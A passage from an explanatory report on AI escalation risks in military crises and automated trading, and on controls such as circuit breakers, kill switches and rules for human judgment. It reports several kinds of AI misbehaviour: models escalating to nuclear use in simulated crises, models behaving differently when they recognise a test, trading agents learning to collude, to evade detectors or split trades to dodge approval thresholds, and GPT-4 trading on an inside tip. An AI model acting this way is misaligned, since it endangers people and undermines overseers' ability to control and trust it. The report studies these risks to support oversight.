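But distance gives people time only if the systems wait for missiles to land before replying. Suppose each side has 90 missiles and fires two for every one the other launches. The waves then double in size from a single missile, and one side runs out during the eighth. If both sides reply three seconds after detecting a launch, they reach the eighth wave in 21 seconds. If they reply only after the missiles land, they reach it in about eight minutes at 60 km, or nearly five hours with the cruise missiles. Waiting for impact gives people far more time, but a side that waits may lose its missiles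 before anyone can fire them. The same fear leads nuclear powers to consider launching on warning, before enemy missiles arrive.

Political leaders usually decide whether a clash becomes a war. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. One of the crew died, but Russia responded mainly with economic sanctions. The 78-second exchange might also end without a war. Even if automated defences caused many more such clashes, most might not lead to war.

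Leaders provide this protection only if they feel free to take their time. A fictional history published by the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018) describes US and Chinese leaders authorising a limited nuclear exchange. The crisis kills millions in less than two hours, although neither side has used fully autonomous weapons. Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe a less extreme scenario, in which software warns a commander that Russian tanks are crossing a border and offers several responses. With minutes to choose and no way to verify the warning, the commander may take the software's advice.

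### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how AI might advise leaders in a conflict by having language models play national leaders. These experiments simulate decisions made over days or longer, so they provide little evidence about how a missile battery would behave in the first ten seconds. They are more relevant to the later stage, when leaders ask for options.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, ran each starting situation ten times and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated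 at the start, even when no country had attacked another, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the peaceful starting situation, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in 7% of its actions.

These results depended heavily on the instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. A request of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting, added to a prompt of about 1,800 words, cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But all eight countries in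 their game received the calming instruction, and a real government could not give that instruction to an enemy's AI. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals.

Only one of these studies had people play the same game, which allows a test of whether models escalate more than people would. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams respond to a fictional crisis near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. Halfway through the game, an automated US weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9. The models were somewhat more aggressive than the experts. Among teams that had taken de-escalatory actions before the accident,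 73% to 86% of the simulated teams acted aggressively after it, compared with 65% of the human teams.

The models were poor at imitating particular people. Describing every simulated player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the outcome. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, even though these included protecting US lives and avoiding escalation.

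Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated longer crises with more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Of 268 nuclear threats and strikes, only 25% led the other side to de-escalate. The models had eight ways to make concessions or surrender and never used any of them.

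The game's rules encouraged this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the models faced no opposition from voters. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to go further than its opponent. A model's side launched an all-out nuclear war only three times, and in two of those GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. A rule that simulated accidents then raised its action to the maximum, without telling the opponent that this was an accident.

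GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different storylines, so they may not explain the whole difference. Still, a government that tested the model only in crises without deadlines would have underestimated how likely it was to use these weapons.

The opponent mattered too. In one alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same scenario, the game reached tactical nuclear use. This is the best experimental support for Scharre's point about testing, because a model that looks safe against a copy of itself can end up in a nuclear war against a rival's model. But each result comes from a single game, and 21 games in total are too few to give reliable rates for each pairing.

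Much larger samples give less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In crisis questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in doctrine, and the study has no human answers for comparison.

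*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in which launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory over an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent presented this as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run, even when it was already winning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt but never with the same prompt in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

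GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all of Touchent's English-language runs, in 64% of its games in Payne's study, and in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of games of that length. Differences in scenarios and rules probably account for most of the rest. None of these figures can be used to estimate what a model would advise in a real crisis.

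The models had nothing real at stake, but neither did the experts in the Taiwan game. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the newer ones often recognise when they are being tested. A model may play to win if it treats a crisis as a game, or show more restraint than it would elsewhere if it treats the crisis as a possible safety test.

### What did Stanislav Petrov's delay achieve?

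One night in September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his report would shape what his superiors did within minutes. As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, Petrov knew the satellite system was new and distrusted it. He also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

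Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50%. Suppose the radars had a 95% chance of detecting real missiles by a certain time. If they had detected nothing by then, the chance of an attack would have fallen from 50% to about 5%. Right after the supposed launch, the lack of a radar detection would not have been evidence against an attack, because real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. The delay was valuable because the evidence improved over time, and because Petrov could get some of it from a source other than the satellites.

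A program could do part of this, since engineers could require two independent kinds of sensor to agree before it reports an attack. It would be harder to write rules for Petrov's other doubts, about whether a new system deserved trust and whether an attack of only five missiles made sense. Scharre notes that people can also follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves but not start a war. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that language models might reason this way too, since they know a lot about the context and developers can train them to be cautious. That may be right, but a model might reason like Petrov in one run and not in the next. Jensen and colleagues found that five runs of the same question about a crisis all gave the same answer only 43% of the time.

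People also vary, and another officer might have reported an attack. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members under pressure reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's computers correctly recorded it climbing. Someone who trusted the computers more might have saved the passengers.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that human intervention can even speed up escalation, as when investors sold during the flash crash. Those investors were protecting their own money, not trying to stop the crash, so the example is weak evidence of how officers ordered to prevent a war would act. Still, it is a fair reason not to assume that adding a person always slows things down, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado is another, since it had one minute to act and used it to fire.

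Petrov had several minutes, a telephone and radars that worked independently of the satellites. An officer on the warship in the 78-second exchange has three seconds and a screen that shows the same data the software uses. An officer as careful as Petrov would make little difference on that ship unless the rules were also changed to make the ship wait.

### The US and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

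In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said this together. The next month, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring deliberate human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had made some form of commitment to human control.

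The Lima statement is not a treaty and sets up no inspections. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning systems and analysis that inform it. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy was broader. It promised to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. This matters because a leader can keep full authority and still choose from options that a model has drafted. On 24% of the crisis questions in the study by Jensen and colleagues, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A leader whose staff asked only once would see one of those answers and could not know about the others.

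The statement also does not cover clashes between conventional forces, where Scharre's flash war would probably begin. Even if a government honoured it fully, two automated defences could fire on each other and leave that government deciding an hour later whether to use nuclear weapons.

Even a stricter agreement would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no way to verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. A country could also show inspectors one version of its software and install another the next day.

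## Do circuit breakers and kill switches keep automated trading under control?

Markets, unlike battlefields, have authorities that can stop everyone at once. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, and regulators added many other controls after the flash crash of 2010. These controls include circuit breakers, which pause trading across a market or in one security when prices move too far, and kill switches, which immediately stop a particular system or all its orders. Most of them were in place before firms could let an AI agent choose its own trades.

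### Where the controls act

Brokers check orders before they reach the market. In the US, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to set credit and capital limits in advance and to block orders that would exceed them. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. Brokers choose the limits themselves, and a limit set too high stops very little. Knight Capital was subject to the rule in 2012, but its account limit could not block orders.

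MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has applied since 2018 and goes further into how firms run their programs. Its technical rules require firms to test an algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset limits, such as on the value of its orders. Every year, firms must check that their systems can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the past six months. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, and firms need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. At the rate Knight lost money, it would have lost less than $1 million in five seconds, but an alert would have limited its losses only if someone had acted on it.

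Exchanges limit price moves in individual securities. In the US, large companies' shares priced above $3 can trade only within a band of 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. The band is 10% for most smaller companies' shares above that price. If the lowest offer to sell a share stays at the bottom of its band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The bands for large companies double in width for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

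The US market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. European exchanges set their own thresholds for pausing single securities, and the EU has no market-wide halt.

### Which control acts first?

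Suppose a faulty program starts selling a large company's shares, which have been trading at $100. It sells $2 million of shares a second, in orders of $100,000, and the price falls by 10 cents a second. The broker blocks any order above $500,000 or priced more than 2% from the last trade, and limits the program to $50 million in total. The table shows when each control would act if the earlier ones had failed.

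| Time | Price | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | $100.00 | Every order passes the checks on size and price |
| 25 s | $97.50 | The $50 million limit blocks further orders |
| 40 s | $96.00 | A trader works out what is wrong and uses the kill switch |
| 50 s | $95.00 | The price band prevents trades below $95 |
| 65 s | $95.00 | The exchange pauses trading in the share |

The market-wide halt never triggers, because even if the company made up 5% of the S&P 500, a 5% fall in its shares would lower the index by only 0.25%.

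If many firms' programs sell together, each within its own limits, the market-wide halt may be the only control that takes effect. Suppose every share in the index falls steadily by 0.5% a minute. Each share's five-minute average then matches its price about two and a half minutes ago, so the share stays only about 1.25% below its average. Exchanges move the price band based on that average only when the average has changed by at least 1%. This can widen the gap to about 2.25%, still well short of the 5% at which trading in a single share can pause. The market-wide halt stops the fall after 14 minutes, when the index is down 7%. Because the average follows the price down, a single share falling by 1% a minute could lose 20% of its value in 20 minutes without a pause.

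### A warning that did not block

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that figure into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's checks blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell in small pieces over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. There were fewer buyers than usual because it was a public holiday in Britain. Stockholm's main share index fell by about 8% and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

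In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, and the German regulator BaFin fined it almost €13 million. According to the FCA, the trader saw a pop-up with 711 warnings and could dismiss it without reading them all. No control rejected the basket as a whole, though even a $1 billion limit would have stopped it.

The program sold as designed, and a check on individual trades could have found nothing unusual in its small orders. Citigroup's controls stopped more than half of the order, and a person stopped nearly all of the rest. But the trader who had made the mistake also had to heed the warnings, and 711 of them appeared at once, which made them easy to dismiss.

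### Do halts calm a falling market?

US markets opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares fell steeply. According to a research note by SEC staff, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. With many securities paused and others not yet open, dealers could not reliably value the baskets or hedge their trades, so many held back from trading. One fund that held the shares in the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close.

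The market-wide halt did not trigger because the S&P 500 index never fell by 7%, although SPY, a fund that tracks it, fell by as much as 7.8%. Many stocks in the index had not opened for trading, so the index still counted them at Friday's closing prices. The exchanges have since changed how trading restarts after a pause, to make repeated pauses in the same security less likely.

In March 2020, the 7% halt stopped US trading on four days, on which the S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. A halt is meant to give investors time to absorb news, and the spreading pandemic was real bad news, so these falls don't show that the halts failed. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, apparently calming the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody knows how trading would have gone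 without the halts.

In *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared trading pauses in individual Nasdaq shares with similar episodes in which trading continued. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between offers to buy and sell was wider. A pause may therefore prevent an absurd price without calming trading in the next few minutes.

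### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5% and a fund has to sell shares that day. Selling at once costs 0.4%, because buyers are scarce. Waiting costs 0.1% if trading continues, but 2% if a halt catches the fund still holding the shares. If *p* is the chance of a halt, the fund should sell at once when

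$$0.1(1-p) + 2p > 0.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.16$$

When a fund sells, it pushes the index closer to the 7% fall that triggers a halt, which gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, shows this effect in a mathematical model of a market. In the model, volatility rose steeply as the price approached the threshold, making a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supported the model's predictions.

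In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when the CSI 300 share index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, then reached the 7% limit within a few minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening, after four days of trading. Chinese shares were already falling because of worries about the economy and the currency, so the halts were not the only cause of the fall. But with two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the market closed. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and none of the four US halts in March 2020 led to a second one that day.

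### What changes when agents learn

Pre-trade checks screen for orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced. The simulated agents that learned to collude did so by trading less, so their orders would have passed these checks more easily than orders from agents that did not collude. A kill switch would not have helped either, because the agents' owners would have seen steady profits and had no reason to use it.

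A halt stops trading but does not change a trading agent's strategy. An agent that has learned to sell into a falling market will still have that strategy when trading resumes 15 minutes later. An agent could also learn to exploit the halt itself. If its training market halted after a 7% fall, it might learn that selling after a 6.5% fall was profitable, without anyone having written a rule about halts. The magnet effect, in which trading ahead of an expected halt pushes prices toward the threshold, would then be stronger and could develop faster than among human traders.

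Switching off an agent can leave its owner with positions that make sense only as part of an unfinished plan. Suppose an agent is buying $200 million of shares and selling the same amount of index futures as a hedge. Someone uses the kill switch when the agent has bought $150 million of shares but sold only $50 million of futures. Cancelling its orders cancels the rest of the hedge, so the firm holds $100 million of unhedged shares and loses $4 million if the market falls by 4%. A trader could quickly fix this, but if the agent held thousands of positions, the firm's staff might not know which ones hedged which.

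Switching off many agents at once can also make a price fall worse. Suppose learning agents place 70% of the offers to buy, and the effect of a sale on the price is inversely proportional to the number of offers. Switching off the agents leaves 30% of the offers, so each sale moves the price 3.3 times as far. In the feedback formula from the first section, *g* might rise from 0.27 to 0.9, so that a 1% fall grows to 10% instead of 1.4%. Market makers' own safety pauses had a similar effect in 2010. A general halt is safer in this respect because it stops the sellers too.

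### New controls inside firms

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has tried to adapt firms' controls to AI agents. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 practices for all kinds of financial institutions. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines a kill switch broadly, as either a complete shutdown, as for a trading algorithm, or a gradual change from autonomous to human operation. A gradual change could reduce stranded positions, for example by letting an agent finish its hedges but open no new trades.

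The draft also proposed limits on the systems an agent can reach, records of its intermediate steps, and tests of how it interacts with other agents. Under the draft, firms would investigate whether staff were approving everything an agent recommended. The FSB noted that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them, so a firm may need another AI to monitor it. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey in which 52% of financial firms reported adopting agents in some form, though more than half of those were still running pilots.

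One suggested control was to require human approval for transactions above a certain value. If an agent makes 1,000 trades a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 33 hours. If only 2% exceed the threshold, checking those takes 40 minutes. But an agent that needs approval for trades above $1 million could learn to make fifty trades of $900,000, so the firm would also need a limit on the total value of its trades.

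These practices are not binding. The FSB (2026) said they were not an international standard and were not designed for the recent risks from the most advanced AI models, though some would help with those risks. Parent (2026), responding for the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group representing banks, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the risks but asked it not to turn the practices into prescriptive requirements.

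The final version, published on 15 October, was stricter about agents. It calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Such a trigger could catch the fifty smaller trades if the firm based it on the agent's total position.

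The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because agents may not respond to the threat of dismissal as employees do. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An agent could therefore become rather different within months of a firm approving it, even if nobody had retrained it. The FSB plans to update the practices as needed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

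### A kill switch for the whole market?

Even if every firm followed the FSB's practices, many well-supervised agents could still sell at the same time. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee thought British regulators were doing too little to prepare for such shocks. Its January 2026 report, which criticised their "wait and see" approach, also called for AI-specific stress tests, as Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports. The committee disagreed with an FCA official who had told it that existing rules gave the regulator "enough regulatory bite". Its chair, Meg Hillier, wrote that she had no confidence that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*.

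The Treasury and the FCA joined the Bank of England in rejecting the criticism. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that they pointed to existing rules, which apply to AI. In its letter of 1 April, the Bank listed years of work, including surveys, guidance on managing model risk, and meetings with firms. It agreed that stress tests were valuable and said it was analysing AI scenarios and would use them in its wider tests. It did not promise the separate AI stress test the committee had asked for.

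The Bank of England had clearly taken some action, but most of the work it listed would help it understand a problem rather than stop one already under way. The committee had also asked the Treasury to bring the main AI and cloud providers under a special oversight regime by the end of 2026. The Bank acknowledged that, more than a year after the regime began, the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

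Three months later, Sarah Breeden, who had signed the letter, went further in her June speech *Agents of change*. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve every action they took. She said regulators would have to ask whether each firm used its models well and whether the whole financial system could observe and contain agents' behaviour. She raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden offered this only as a question that the Bank's work on simulated markets could examine, although Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* presents it as a plan under exploration.

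If the kill switch stopped all trading, it would be a circuit breaker with a different trigger. It could be used before prices had fallen by 7%, but someone would have to recognise in time that AI was the cause, and researchers still disagree about what caused the 2010 crash.

If the switch stopped only AI agents, officials would need to know which orders came from them. EU and UK rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order, but the identifier does not show whether that algorithm follows fixed rules or learned its strategy. Stopping only the agents would also remove their offers to buy while other traders kept selling. Officials could reduce the damage by limiting how fast agents may sell while letting them keep buying, but traders who expected the limit might still sell early, as they do before a halt.

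### Building the rules into training

Some regulators would prefer trading agents that do not need to be stopped. In the speech that introduced "Val" and "Flo", Jonathan Hall suggested training agents to follow regulators' rule books. Breeden has asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

The simplest method is to fine the agent in training whenever it breaks a rule. In the earlier example, Flo made $850,000 by pushing a fund into a forced sale. If a simulated regulator catches 5% of such attempts, the fine must exceed $17 million to make the strategy unprofitable on average. The agent may also learn to avoid the detector, for example by waiting two seconds to cancel large orders if the detector flags those cancelled within one second.

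Some rules are difficult to turn into a penalty. US law defines spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel an order before it trades, and an agent has no stated intention to check. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so penalizing every cancellation would punish useful trading. A language model can read the rule but may still break it, as GPT-4 did when it traded on an inside tip.

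Adding a public goal to a trading agent's reward can backfire if the designers choose the wrong measure. In the earlier collusion example, where an asset was worth $12 more than usual, competing earned each agent $16 and raised the price by $8, while holding back earned $18 and raised it by $6. If a regulator tries to calm the market by charging each agent $1 for every dollar the price moves, competing earns $8 and holding back earns $12, so the charge makes collusion more attractive. If the regulator instead charges $2 for every dollar by which the price falls short of the asset's value, competing earns $8 and holding back earns $6, making competition more profitable.

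The better charge depends on what the asset is worth, which designers know in a simulated market but nobody knows in a real one at the time of the trade. An agent could learn the right behavior in simulation and then lose it if its owner kept training it on live profits. A firm that kept the charge might also earn less than rivals that dropped it. Regulators would therefore have to require the charge of every firm and inspect each retrained version, but the FSB's voluntary practices give them no power to do either.

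## Do requirements for human control work for military AI?

No outside body can fine an army whose controls fail, as a financial regulator can fine a bank, so armed forces have written most of the rules on autonomous weapons themselves. Nearly all of these rules call for some kind of human control, and governments have argued for more than a decade about what kind.

### What makes control "meaningful"?

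Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, calling for such control over every individual attack. The phrase did not specify what the person has to do, which helps explain why governments with very different aims were willing to discuss it.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control, adapting a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to destroy tanks but spare ambulances, the weapon must hold its fire when an ambulance parks beside a tank. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others can rightly hold them responsible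 for the result.

Suppose an engineer knows that a weapon's tank classifier often fails in snow, but doesn't know where the army will use the weapon. The officer who launches it knows that it is snowing, but has never heard of the fault. Neither knows enough to prevent a mistake, so tracing fails, even though the officer gave a deliberate order and will probably get the blame.

Neither condition mentions the loop, so a weapon that nobody can recall could in principle meet both, while one whose every shot needs approval could fail both if the person approving has only seconds to decide and does not understand how the software works. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop classifying systems by the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a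 safe distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person must contribute, and that it draws attention away from people who made important choices earlier.

Tracking and tracing are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for preventing one. An inspector cannot measure tracking, and whether a system meets that requirement depends on whose reasons count as relevant. A drone that carries out an order to attack a hospital is responding to its commander's reasons. It fails the tracking requirement only if the relevant reasons include those behind the laws of war, and to meet the requirement it would then have to disobey the order.

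### The American standard

The US avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible and that judgment did not require manual control of the weapon. By this standard, a commander who decides when, where and why to launch an autonomous weapon has exercised judgment, even if nobody can call the weapon back. Article 36 wanted control over each attack, so one launch decision that led to several attacks would not be enough.

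The directive's procedures are more specific than its standard. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three officials at that level must approve them again before they enter service. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt, but only if they attack objects, not people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

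The directive covers only weapons. This leaves a large gap, because software that recommends targets for a person to approve does not count as an autonomous weapon, however briefly the person reviews them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend the definition to software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The paper also urges the US to adopt autonomy faster, so its argument is hard to dismiss as campaigning against autonomous weapons.

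On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though practice may have changed anyway. A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to warn about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment.

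Congress may define the standard itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The House version is less specific, and it is uncertain whether the Senate's text will become law.

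### Ban some weapons, or limit them all?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict all others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds calls letting an algorithm decide who lives or dies a "moral red line" and says better technology cannot fix this. If Hinds is right, the objection would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

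Critics can answer that artillery also kills people without anyone considering them as individuals. A more practical reason to treat people differently from tanks is that the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier can gain that protection in a second, through a gesture that a camera may miss. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, adds that criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. A ban would not stop all of them, but it might discourage companies from perfecting and selling software that targets people.

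Supporters of control by design would rather regulate how armies build, test and use a weapon. DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control in this way, through scattered policies that nobody has joined together. Time and area limits are the simplest example. If a weapon searches an area containing *N* civilian vehicles and has a chance *q* of mistaking each one for a target, the chance of at least one mistake is

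$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If *q*, the chance of mistaking any one civilian vehicle for a target, is one in 1,000 and there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, a search of 10 square kilometres has about a 5% chance of at least one mistake. A search of 100 square kilometres has a 39% chance. Longer searches are also riskier because more traffic passes through. A commander who limits the area and duration of a search controls much of the risk without choosing the target, provided that someone knows *q*.

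The ICRC accepts limits of this kind for autonomous weapons it would not ban, so the two positions overlap more than they appear to in public debate. The main disagreement is over whether any limits could make it acceptable to use autonomous weapons to target people.

A 2026 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* argued that some off-the-loop systems are permissible. The case for such weapons is easiest to make at sea. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine lay in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. Almost no civilians travel by submarine, so a supervisor would have had little to check, and a radio link would have been hard to maintain. People made the important moral decisions when they chose where to lay the mine and what kind of target it would attack.

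A decision made in advance can also go out of date. A mine that stays active for months may still explode after a ceasefire. An off-the-loop weapon is easier to justify if it searches for only twenty minutes. It is harder to justify on land, where a road that was empty at launch may fill with refugees.

### When the radio link fails

Any rule that relies on a supervisor fails when jamming cuts the supervisor's link to the weapon. An army could still meet the Senate bill's requirement for a way to stop a weapon by programming its drones to abort their attack when they lose the link, but this would be expensive because it would need more drones. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60% of flights, and three-quarters of the drones that complete their attack hit the target. The army would need about 13 drones for every ten hits if the jammed drones continued, and about 33 if they aborted.

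Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. CSIS, however, judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Both sides in Ukraine also get around jamming by flying some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot in control but limit range and can snag.

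Time limits work well without a communications link because the weapon has its own clock. Area limits are less reliable because jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the pilot's signal. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* mentions a Ukrainian drone that hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, possibly because of Russian jamming. If so, jamming led the drone to attack in a country that was not at war.

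A ban on targeting people doesn't depend on a link either, but it would not have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia if the drone was looking for a propane tank, as investigators inferred. Another ICRC proposal, from 2021, would have addressed that attack more directly by confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present.

### When there are thousands of targets

Another weakness is that the proposed treaty wouldn't cover a long target list if an officer approved each name after 20 seconds, because the treaty concerns weapons that attack without a person's approval. Campaigners could reply that such approval isn't meaningful control. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes wide support for prohibiting any autonomous weapon that lacks meaningful control. But even if a treaty covered target lists, someone would have to decide how long a review should take.

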